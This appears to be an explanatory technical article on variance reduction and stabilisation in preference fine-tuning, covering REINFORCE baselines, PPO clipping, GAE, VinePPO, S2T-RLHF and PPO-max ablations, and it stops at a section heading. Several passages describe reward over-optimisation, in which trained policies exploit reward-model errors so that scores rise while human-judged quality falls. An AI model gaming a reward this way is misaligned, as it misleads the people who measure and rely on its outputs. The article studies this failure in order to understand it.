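# Variance reduction in preference-based fine-tuning: baselines, clipping and other stabilising practices

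## How preference fine-tuning estimates a gradient, and why the estimate is noisy

Preference-based fine-tuning, a late stage in training large language models, adjusts a model that already writes fluent text so that its responses come closer to the ones people choose when they compare two. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT. As with most neural networks, training proceeds in small steps, and each step follows a gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that would raise its expected score fastest.

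The exact gradient is an average over every response the model could produce, which is far too many to enumerate. Training programs therefore estimate it from a sample of responses, and two samples can give very different estimates. Techniques that shrink those differences are called variance reduction. Engineers combine them with other stabilising practices, such as clipping, several of which reduce noise but introduce a systematic error.

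### From comparisons to a score

The classic recipe has three steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the dataset sizes for InstructGPT. First, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model on roughly 10,000 instructions with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. Second, people compare alternative responses to the same prompt (the text a user enters), and the developers use these choices, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model that gives any response a numerical score. Third, reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts adjusts the language model towards responses with higher scores.

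Comparisons are easier to collect than ideal answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a student who asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. One response suggests apologising and proposing a new deadline, and the other advises saying they were busy. Most people can pick the better one at once, though they might struggle to write the best possible reply.

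To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training picks the scoring function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, the data determine only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the fit unchanged. The zero point of a preference reward is arbitrary, but it matters a great deal for the noise in the gradient estimate.

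The language model goes by the name of policy in this literature, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It grows as the policy diverges from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the supervised model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. According to *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), responses lose coherence without the penalty. The paper includes it in a single penalised reward for each response, $R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, whose average is exactly $J$.

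A related method replaces the reward model with a verifiable reward, which is an automatic check of, for example, whether a maths answer is correct. Its gradient has the same form, and many recent measurements of gradient noise come from this method. But a checker's errors differ from those of a learned reward model, so these measurements may not apply to preference training.

### The REINFORCE gradient

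Take one prompt and hold it fixed. The expected reward is a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Nobody can evaluate this sum. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. The way out is an identity from elementary calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, which puts a probability back into each term and makes the sum an average:

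$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

We can estimate an average over the policy's own responses by sampling $B$ of them, computing the bracketed term for each, and taking the mean. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and the other reinforcement learning methods common in RLHF build on it.

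The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ points in the direction that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward scales it. Because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the vector is a sum with one term per token, and the reward multiplies every term equally. If all rewards are positive, every sampled response is pushed towards higher probability, including the bad ones. The policy improves only because good responses get a slightly larger push, and this difference accumulates over many samples.

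### Bias, variance and a two-response example

The bias of an estimator is the gap between its average and the true gradient. Its variance is the average squared distance between a single estimate and that average. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write the expected squared error of a batch gradient $\hat g_B$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B - g\|^2 = \|\text{bias}\|^2 + \frac{V}{B},$$

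where $g$ is the true gradient, $V$ the variance of a single-response estimate and $B$ the number of independent responses. A larger batch shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone.

The raw size of $V$ is not very informative, because halving every reward cuts $V$ to a quarter without making the estimates more reliable. Common optimisers such as AdamW also largely undo changes in gradient length. Wei and colleagues therefore divide $V$ by the squared length of the average estimate. This ratio, which they call the noise scale, equals the batch size at which noise and signal are the same size.

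A policy with one parameter shows how large the ratio can get. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 11 and 10, and a logit $\theta$ sets the probability of the first, $p=\sigma(\theta)$. The expected reward is $10+p$, so the true gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. At $\theta=0$, each response has probability 0.5 and the gradient is 0.25.

REINFORCE estimates the gradient from samples. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p=0.5$ for the first response and $-p=-0.5$ for the second, so sampling the first gives the estimate $11\times 0.5=5.5$ and sampling the second gives $10\times(-0.5)=-5$. Their average is 0.25, which is the true gradient, so the estimator is unbiased. But its standard deviation is 5.25, or 21 times the true gradient, and the noise scale is $21^2=441$. A single-sample update has the wrong sign half the time, and even with 441 samples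 the sign is wrong in roughly 15% of batches.

### Why a baseline leaves the average unchanged

Both rewards in the example are large and nearly equal, so the part they share makes up almost all of the weight on each gradient sample. The remedy is to weight the gradient by $R(x,y)-b(x)$ instead, where the baseline $b(x)$ is a number close to the typical reward. This difference is the simplest form of an advantage.

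The subtraction introduces no bias, provided the baseline does not depend on the sampled response. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, give the short proof. The baseline adds $-b(x)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to each estimate, and the average of that term, leaving out the minus sign, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b(x)\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

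The probabilities of all responses sum to one whatever the parameters are, so $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over responses sampled from the policy when every response has the same weight. This is also why the derivation of REINFORCE can treat the penalised reward $R$ as fixed. $R$ contains $\log\pi_\theta$, so differentiating it adds a term to the gradient, but that term is a constant times $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ and averages to zero.

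The baseline must be independent of the response it is applied to. The first step of the proof takes $b$ out of the sum, which is valid only if $b$ has the same value for every $y$. If each response's own reward were used as its baseline, every estimate would be zero, eliminating the gradient along with the variance. A baseline can be random as long as it carries no information about the response it is applied to. Choi and colleagues therefore sample two responses per prompt and predict the baseline for each from the policy's internal states on the other.

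In the example, subtracting a baseline of 10.5 changes the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5. Sampling the first response then gives $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and sampling the second gives $-0.5\times-0.5=0.25$, so either sample gives the true gradient.

| Rewards | Baseline | Estimate from first response | Estimate from second response | Average | Standard deviation | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
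| 111 and 110 | none | 55.5 | −55 | 0.25 | 55.25 | 48,841 |
| 11 and 10 | none | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 441 |
| 11 and 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows describe reward models that differ by a constant but fit the human comparisons equally well. Without a baseline, adding that constant multiplies the number of samples needed by more than a hundred.

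The noise cancels perfectly only because the example is so small. With thousands of possible responses and billions of parameters, no single number removes all the noise, and the baseline that minimises variance is generally not the mean reward. But a baseline still reduces variance at scale. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes, the baseline lowered the gradient variance of the paper's estimator at every number of responses per prompt tested. The reduction was largest with few responses and shrank as the number grew.

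### Where the noise comes from

Sampling is the root of it. Developers generate responses with deliberate randomness, so the same prompt yields different text, different scores and different gradients each time. Prompts vary as well. Choi and colleagues separate the two contributions for a batch of $B$ responses, with $m$ responses to each prompt:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}.$$

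Here $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the spread of gradients among responses to one prompt, and $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the spread among prompts. For a fixed total number of responses, sampling the same prompt repeatedly makes the $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ term larger. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with verifiable rewards, eight responses to each of $B/8$ prompts gave noisier gradients than one response to each of $B$ prompts, and the gap was wider when the prompts mixed several subjects. Both setups used baselines computed beforehand from separate responses, so the comparison measures the noise added by repetition but not its main benefit, which is that several responses to one prompt supply a baseline for each other. That baseline is unreliable when there are few responses per prompt.

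Longer responses add noise because each token contributes a term to the gradient. Given the text before it, a token's term averages zero, so the cross-products between tokens also average zero, and the expected squared norm of the sum equals the sum of the tokens' expected squared norms. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues deduce that the variance is at most proportional to the number of tokens. *VL Norm* (2025) reports a direct measurement consistent with this bound. Across 128 responses to a single maths question, the squared distance of each response's gradient from the mean gradient grew roughly in line with response length. The same pattern appeared for a few more questions and in another layer, all with verifiable rewards.

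In preference training, the score arrives only once, at the end of the response, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that this is worst for early tokens. It defines a token's advantage as the final reward minus a prediction of that reward made at that token, and shows that the advantage's variance is at least the variance of the reward minus twice the covariance between reward and prediction. Without discounting, the reward term is the same for every token, so the conclusion also depends on an assumption about the predictor, that its predictions track the final score less closely near the start of a response than near the end. That seems likely enough, but it does not follow from the inequality.

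Rare choices produce larger log-probability gradients than common ones. If the first response in the example had probability 0.01, drawing it would give a log-probability derivative of 0.99, while drawing the other would give −0.01. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on agents that act over many turns, treats gradient variance as a product of two factors. The first is the average squared length of the log-probability gradient, which rare actions increase. The second is the spread of the reward around the baseline, which is the only factor a baseline can reduce.

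Errors in the reward can add either variance or bias to the gradient estimate. If the score contains a fresh random error each time, with mean zero and no connection to the response, the error acts like a random baseline, raising the variance but leaving the average gradient unchanged. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves this for REINFORCE and bounds the extra variance by a quantity that shrinks as the number of sampled responses grows.

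A reward model's errors are mostly bias, though they begin as noise in human judgement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, ten participants judged pairs of responses again after three days and chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when their preference was slight. The sample is small, and preferences about personalised answers may be less stable than most. Once a reward model has been trained on such labels, it is a fixed function that gives the same response the same wrong score every time, so a larger batch does not average the error away. Liu and colleagues add that optimisation makes the problem worse, since the policy can drift towards responses whose scores are too high.

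Indirect evidence suggests that even with a baseline, a gradient estimated from several thousand responses is still mostly noise. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with verifiable rewards. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt and so has a baseline built in. If noise dominates a batch gradient, its length should fall as one over the square root of the batch size, an exponent of −0.5. The fitted exponent was −0.468 between 64 and 1,024 prompts, with eight responses each. The decline flattened only at the largest sizes. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts cut the length to 0.82 of its value, where pure noise would have given 0.71. Taken at face value, the 0.82 figure implies a noise scale near 30,000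 responses. This inference is rough, because the learning rate changed with the batch size and the runs did not pass through identical policies.

### Trading variance for bias

Because the gradient estimate is so noisy, accepting a small bias can be worthwhile if it reduces the variance. PPO makes this trade-off through a value network, or critic, a second model that predicts the reward still to come. Using the critic only as a baseline adds no bias. PPO can also replace part of the actual reward with the critic's predictions, which is called bootstrapping, but errors in those predictions then bias the gradient estimate.

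Wei and colleagues approximate the expected cosine between the batch gradient and the true one as $c/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, where $B$ is the batch size, $\nu$ is the noise scale and $c$ is the cosine for the average estimate, which falls below 1 when bias changes its direction. When batches are small, the cosine depends mainly on noise, so a biased estimator with low noise can align better with the true gradient than an unbiased, noisier one. As batches grow, the cosine rises towards $c$ but cannot exceed it. Their more than 1,200 training runs, most of them on simulated control tasks, broadly followed this pattern. On maths with verifiable rewards, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most heavily on its critic once batches reached 1,024 responses, and caught up with the variants that relied on it less.

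Clipping also introduces bias, and the word covers three operations that people often confuse. Reward clipping limits a response's score to a chosen range before the score weights the gradient. Ratio clipping, a part of PPO, applies to each token's term in the objective. Once the token's probability has moved a set distance in the favoured direction from its value under the policy that generated the response, ratio clipping removes any gain from moving it further. Gradient-norm clipping shortens the whole gradient, once it has been calculated, to a fixed length if it is longer than that.

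The two-response example shows how such bias can arise. With no baseline, capping the rewards at 10 changes the estimates to 5 and −5. Capping the length of single-response gradients at 1 changes them to 1 and −1. Either cap reduces the variance but also makes the average zero, leaving no signal to learn from. Ratio clipping would not change the first update, because the policy has not yet moved.

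### Lower variance, a steadier run and a better model

A change to the estimator can affect gradient variance, the steadiness of training and the quality of the final model, and researchers measure each differently. To measure gradient variance, they freeze the policy, draw many batches and compare the gradients. To assess steadiness, they check whether the reward, the divergence from the reference model and the gradient norm move smoothly over a whole run, and whether performance collapses. To evaluate the final model, they have people or independent judges read its responses.

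Consistent gradient estimates can make a run steady without improving the responses. In the example, suppose the reward model mistakenly scores the better response 10 and the worse one 11, and the baseline is 10.5. Every estimate then points in exactly the wrong direction. The run will look smooth and the score will rise while the responses get worse, which is the simplest case of what researchers call over-optimisation. A very low learning rate can also produce a steady run, even from noisy gradients, but with little improvement.

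Reducing variance with a larger batch can slow learning. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch size in their maths experiments and kept the learning rate fixed, the policy needed 67% more responses to reach the same accuracy. Each update was more reliable, but the same number of responses produced half as many updates, and the updates were no larger. Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size removed most of the slowdown.

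A baseline can affect which action a policy settles on, as well as the variance of the gradient estimate. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a policy that chooses among three actions with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0. They shifted the minimum-variance baseline up or down by 0.5, which gives two estimators with identical variance. With the lower baseline, some runs settled permanently on the second-best action, while every run they plotted with the higher baseline reached the best. A low baseline makes most actions look better than expected, so whichever action is sampled becomes more likely and soon takes probability away from the rest. They also proved that in such a problem the policy can settle on the wrong action with the minimum-variance baseline, yet be certain to reach the best action with another baseline that has larger variance.

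These results concern natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each update and can take very large steps when an action is rare. They therefore serve more as a warning for language models than as a prediction about them. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a later theoretical paper on the same method, found that the variance is unbounded with or without a baseline. The usual baseline, the expected reward, instead makes the updates less aggressive.

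At least one study has directly tested the trade-off between bias and variance in preference training of language models. Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and varied how much the advantage relied on the critic's predictions instead of the actual final reward. More reliance on the critic reduced variance but increased bias. The reward fell steadily as this reliance increased, and the setting with the highest variance and no bootstrapping bias did best. They suggest that noise does less harm here than in reinforcement learning from scratch because a fine-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. However, the reward curves show the reward model's scores, which may differ from human judgments of the responses.

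## PPO with a learned value network: the summarisation recipe and its reproduction

Much of today's standard RLHF practice comes from an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to write summaries of at most 48 tokens, using about 65,000 human comparisons. They used a separate value network to predict rewards, whereas a 2019 OpenAI project had used a single network both to write text and to predict rewards. They also shifted the reward model's output so that the human-written summaries in the dataset scored zero on average, which removes the arbitrary offset that caused so much noise in the two-response example.

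People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did even better. Some of the preference was due to length, since the trained models wrote longer summaries. After correcting for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of comparisons.

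### One PPO step

The recipe repeats the same cycle thousands of times. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the OpenAI system with open models and kept nearly all of its settings. The settings below come from their paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

First, the policy writes one summary for each of 512 posts, and the reward model scores each finished summary. A summary that does not end within the length limit gets a fixed score of −1, because the reward model learned to score only complete text.

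Next, the program spreads the KL penalty over the tokens. The reward for token $t$ of a summary with $T$ tokens is

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token and $\beta=0.05$. These rewards add up to the penalised reward $R(x,y)$ for the whole summary. The value network then predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come, and the program combines rewards and predictions into an advantage $\hat A_t$ for each token.

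Finally, the program updates the policy four times on the same 512 summaries. Reusing them saves the cost of generating new text, but after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when sampled,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

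and maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \varepsilon = 0.2.$$

Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when sampled and its advantage is positive. The objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stays flat, so the token contributes no further gradient. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. If the token's advantage is positive but its probability has fallen to 0.05, the unclipped term is smaller, and its gradient still pushes the probability back up. Updates from other tokens can move a probability past these limits.

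Every ratio should equal 1 in the first of the four updates, so the network must give the same probabilities both times. Huang and colleagues therefore switch off dropout, a common training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

The value network trains on the same batch by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Its loss is also clipped, which limits the benefit of moving a prediction more than 0.2 from its previous value.

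### What lambda trades

The advantages come from generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a method that John Schulman and colleagues developed before PPO. It starts from the surprise at each token, which is the reward received there plus the change in the value network's prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt with the text before token $t$, and the value after the last token is zero. The advantage adds up the surprises from token $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

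$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The general formula also discounts later rewards, but the summarisation recipe does not.

Suppose a three-token response gets a final reward of 1 with no KL penalty, and the value network predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 before the three tokens. The surprises are then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. With $\lambda=0$, the first token's advantage is its own surprise, 0.3. With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the first prediction, 0.8. With $\lambda=0.95$, the advantage is $0.3+0.95\times0.1+0.9025\times0.4=0.756$.

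Collecting the terms shows how much each setting relies on the value network. The last column gives the result when the second prediction is 0.9 instead of 0.5.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on final reward | Weight on second prediction | Weight on third prediction | First token's advantage | Advantage if second prediction is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.756 | 0.776 |
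| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With $\lambda=1$, the advantage depends on the outcome of the sampled response, so randomness in the later tokens adds noise to the first token's gradient. A lower $\lambda$ reduces this noise by replacing part of that outcome with the value network's estimate of the average outcome.

The price is bias whenever the network is wrong. If $e_t$ is the error in the prediction at $s_t$, the error in the advantage is

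$$-e_t + (1-\lambda)\big(e_{t+1} + \lambda e_{t+2} + \lambda^2 e_{t+3} + \dots\big).$$

The first term depends only on the text before the token, so like any baseline it adds no bias, though it can add variance. The other terms depend on which token the policy chose. If the network overestimates the value after a certain token, that token gets too much credit every time it is chosen. At $\lambda=1$ the factor $1-\lambda$ is zero, so these terms vanish.

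The effect of using 0.95 instead of 1 grows with the length of the summary. For the first token of a 48-token summary, the reward model's score has a weight of $0.95^{47}$, or about 9%, and the value network's predictions make up the other 91%. Both summarisation projects used 0.95. Ahmadian and colleagues later obtained their highest preference reward at 1.

### Where the value network starts

A value network that starts from random parameters makes useless predictions until it has learned from many responses. Stiennon and colleagues initialised theirs with the parameters of the reward model, which already held a representation of summary quality. They kept the value network separate from the policy because its large early updates to shared parameters could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities. In their comparison, separate networks reached a higher reward than a shared one but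 used more memory. We can't tell from that comparison how much starting from the reward model helped.

Huang and colleagues followed the same practice, citing earlier work in which this initialisation improved the first gradients and reduced drift from the reference model. But they also found that the reward model's outputs before the end of a summary were almost always negative. The model trains only on the score at the end, so nothing constrains its earlier outputs. In one example, the outputs near the start were around −5, while the final score was 0.65.

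A value network copied from such a model therefore begins with large errors. Suppose every prediction is 5 too low. By the error formula with $\lambda=0.95$, the last token's advantage is then 5 too high, while that of a token 47 places earlier is only about 0.45 too high. Ending the summary would therefore look better than it is until the value network adapted. Since the initial predictions can be far off, the copied parameters probably help by encoding useful features of the text.

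### The 2024 reproduction

Huang and colleagues trained models from the open Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran each size with four random seeds, which vary chance elements such as data order. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had tuned the rate separately for each stage. The fixed rate makes the results easier to reproduce, though tuning might have prevented some of the failures.

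As in the original work, summaries from larger trained models were preferred more often. The reproduction's best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries in nearly 80% of comparisons. GPT-3.5 judged these comparisons, so the figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's results from human judges. PPO also beat supervised training alone at every summary length. Its win rate rose with length, which could mean that longer summaries were better or that GPT-3.5 is biased towards them.

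Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs produced poor summaries despite earning a higher penalised reward than the other runs. Their KL divergence from the reference model reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 chose their summaries less than 20% of the time. Whole sentences had run together into one long string without spaces. At $\beta=0.05$, the penalty for a divergence of 85 is 4.25 points, which the reward model's score more than offset.

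This is over-optimisation, and the reward model is a likelier cause than noisy gradients. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance, compared with 77% for the largest. They matched human choices more often, on 63% of pairs compared with 69% for the largest. A lower-variance estimator would have fitted the policy more closely to such a reward model's scores, but a stronger KL penalty might have helped.

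Stiennon and colleagues had deliberately tested for the same danger by training a series of policies against an early reward model, weakening the KL penalty step by step, and asking people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation the human ratings fell while the reward model's predicted ratings kept rising. Eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

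### Reward and advantage whitening

The OpenAI code from 2019 rescales numbers at two points in each step, and Huang and colleagues reproduced both. One is advantage whitening, which subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation. The mean acts as an extra baseline shared by all tokens. The division changes the length of the policy gradient but not its direction, which keeps updates similar in size as reward scores grow or shrink.

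Reward whitening comes earlier, before the program calculates advantages. It also subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but then adds the mean back:

$$r_t' = \frac{r_t - m}{s} + m.$$

Huang and colleagues treated reward whitening as optional and trained models with and without it. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. At similar lengths, the two versions performed about equally well, so most of the loss in preference seems to come from the shorter summaries. The comparison shows no benefit from whitening to the final model.

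The formula suggests one possible cause. Consider a 50-token summary with a final score of 4.5 and no KL penalty. The mean reward per token is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.63. Whitening raises the final reward to 7.09 but turns each of the 49 zeros into about −0.05. Each additional token therefore adds a small negative reward, which favours stopping early. If the mean reward were negative, the zeros would become positive instead, so this explanation needs to be tested. The 2023 experiments behind PPO-max, a variant of PPO built for stability, also compared ways of rescaling rewards.

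### Extra rollouts in place of the value network

The summarisation work did not establish how accurate the value network's predictions were. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) measured this in *VinePPO*, using verifiable rewards for maths. At each step of a solution, they let the policy finish the problem 256 times and took the share of correct answers as the true value. A prediction counted as accurate if it fell within 0.05 of that share. The accuracy of PPO's value network rose slowly to 65%. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the network picked the best one at close to chance for most of training.

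A standard check had not revealed the problem. The network explained 70–90% of the variance in outcomes, which usually indicates a well-trained critic. The score was plausibly high because much of the variance lies between easy and hard problems. A network that recognises hard problems can score well even if it cannot identify which step of a solution helped.

VinePPO removes the value network and applies the 256-sample idea on a smaller scale. At each reasoning step, the policy generates nine extra continuations, called rollouts, and their average reward estimates the value at that point. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. VinePPO uses the rollouts only to estimate values and does not train on them directly. The gradient is unbiased for any number of rollouts, and more rollouts make it less noisy.

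Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on two maths datasets with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, keeping the settings they had tuned for PPO. It reached higher test accuracy than PPO in every case. Each iteration took up to five times as long for the small model and twice as long for the large one, because VinePPO generates extra text. But it matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time for the small model and about two thirds for the large one. Increasing the number of rollouts from one to three and then to nine improved the results each time.

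The PPO runs in this comparison used $\lambda=1$, which had worked best in tuning. Errors in the value network therefore added variance to the gradient but no bias, even though the network's predictions were biased. VinePPO's gain is best explained by lower variance. If the policy solves a problem half the time from a given point, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 0.24 for the difference between two nine-rollout averages.

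The result may not carry over to preference training. Checking a maths answer automatically takes almost no compute, whereas every extra rollout of an ordinary response would need a pass through the reward model. The rollouts would also estimate the expected reward-model score, including any mistakes in it. Better estimates of that score would not have prevented the two summarisation runs from failing.

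### Dividing a preference score among sentences

*S2T-RLHF* keeps PPO and a single preference reward per response, but divides the credit first among sentences and then among the tokens in each. To estimate how much a sentence matters, it deletes one word at a time, up to three times per sentence, and records how the reward model's score changes. A bargaining formula turns these changes into shares that add up to one, and a small network then splits each sentence's share among its tokens.

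The shares rescale the advantage $A$ of the whole response. If $w_t$ is a token's share, $\bar w$ the average share and $\mu$ a mixing strength between 0 and 1, the token's advantage is

$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\mu) + \mu\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big].$$

The clip stops any single token from dominating the update. Since shares are never negative, all tokens in a response are normally pushed in the same direction, so a poor sentence in a good response still becomes more likely, though by a smaller amount. Each token's share also depends on the text that follows it, which in general changes the average gradient. The method therefore introduces bias in exchange for steadier updates, unlike VinePPO, whose estimate is unbiased.

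The experiments used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and three seeds. They measured how steady training was, but not the variance of gradients at a fixed policy. The table gives averages for steps 0–1,000 (early) and 5,000–6,000 (late), with reported spreads, and lower values mean steadier training.

| Measure | Standard PPO, early | S2T-RLHF, early | Standard PPO, late | S2T-RLHF, late |
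|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-to-step change in the PPO objective | 0.011 ± 0.034 | 0.001 ± 0.013 | 0.011 ± 0.026 | 0.007 ± 0.014 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.0041 ± 0.0025 | 0.0042 ± 0.0014 | 0.0052 ± 0.0014 | 0.0084 ± 0.0029 |
| Variance of reward scores in a batch | 0.11 ± 0.34 | 0.25 ± 0.37 | 0.24 ± 0.33 | 0.45 ± 0.42 |
| Variance of policy entropy over time | 3.12 ± 1.79 | 2.85 ± 1.75 | 2.95 ± 1.80 | 2.85 ± 1.91 |

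The objective fluctuated much less early on and somewhat less later. Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are, was also slightly steadier. However, the reward scores varied more within a batch, and by the late window the policy had drifted further from the reference model. Most of these differences are inconclusive with three seeds, because the spreads are often larger than the averages. The clearest contrast is with two older methods that assign credit token by token. In an illustrative run at a high learning rate, their training reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while S2T-RLHF's remained comparatively stable.

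Other models judged the responses. In two further setups, GPT-4o-mini preferred S2T-RLHF to standard PPO in 58% of comparisons with a 2-billion-parameter policy and 57% with a 4-billion-parameter policy. It preferred standard PPO in 28% and 30%, and the rest were ties. S2T-RLHF's training steps took 82% longer than standard PPO's, mostly because of the extra reward-model calls for the shortened sentences.

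## Which PPO stabilisers mattered: the PPO-max ablations

The summarisation projects used many stabilising practices at once and tested only a few of them separately. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), a group from Fudan University and ByteDance, ran a broader set of tests on chat assistants in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to be helpful and harmless, switched individual practices on and off, and combined the best ones into a version of PPO that they called PPO-max.

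Most of these ablations used a random subset of the group's Chinese data, with the policy initialised from a supervised model and the value network from a reward model. The researchers stopped many runs once the curves were clear enough to compare, so the ablations are better evidence of how training behaves than of how good the final model is.

### Smooth curves and worse answers

With plain PPO, the training loss settled smoothly and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 did not find the higher-scoring responses better. The policy had learned to use patterns that the reward model overrated in all its answers, which became longer and more formulaic. Zheng and colleagues call this form of over-optimisation pattern collapse. It was not visible in the loss or the reward.

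Other measurements did indicate that a run was failing. As reward scores drifted away from human judgement, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model and the length of its responses changed markedly. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the policy finds its own text, fell, and the distribution of reward scores developed a long tail of unusually high values. However, length and perplexity changed in much the same way early in every run, including the stable ones, so a rise in length alone does not prove that a run is failing.

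An accurate reward model did not guarantee good PPO results either. The reward model ranked pairs of responses about as accurately after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step version.

### Rescaling and clipping the scores

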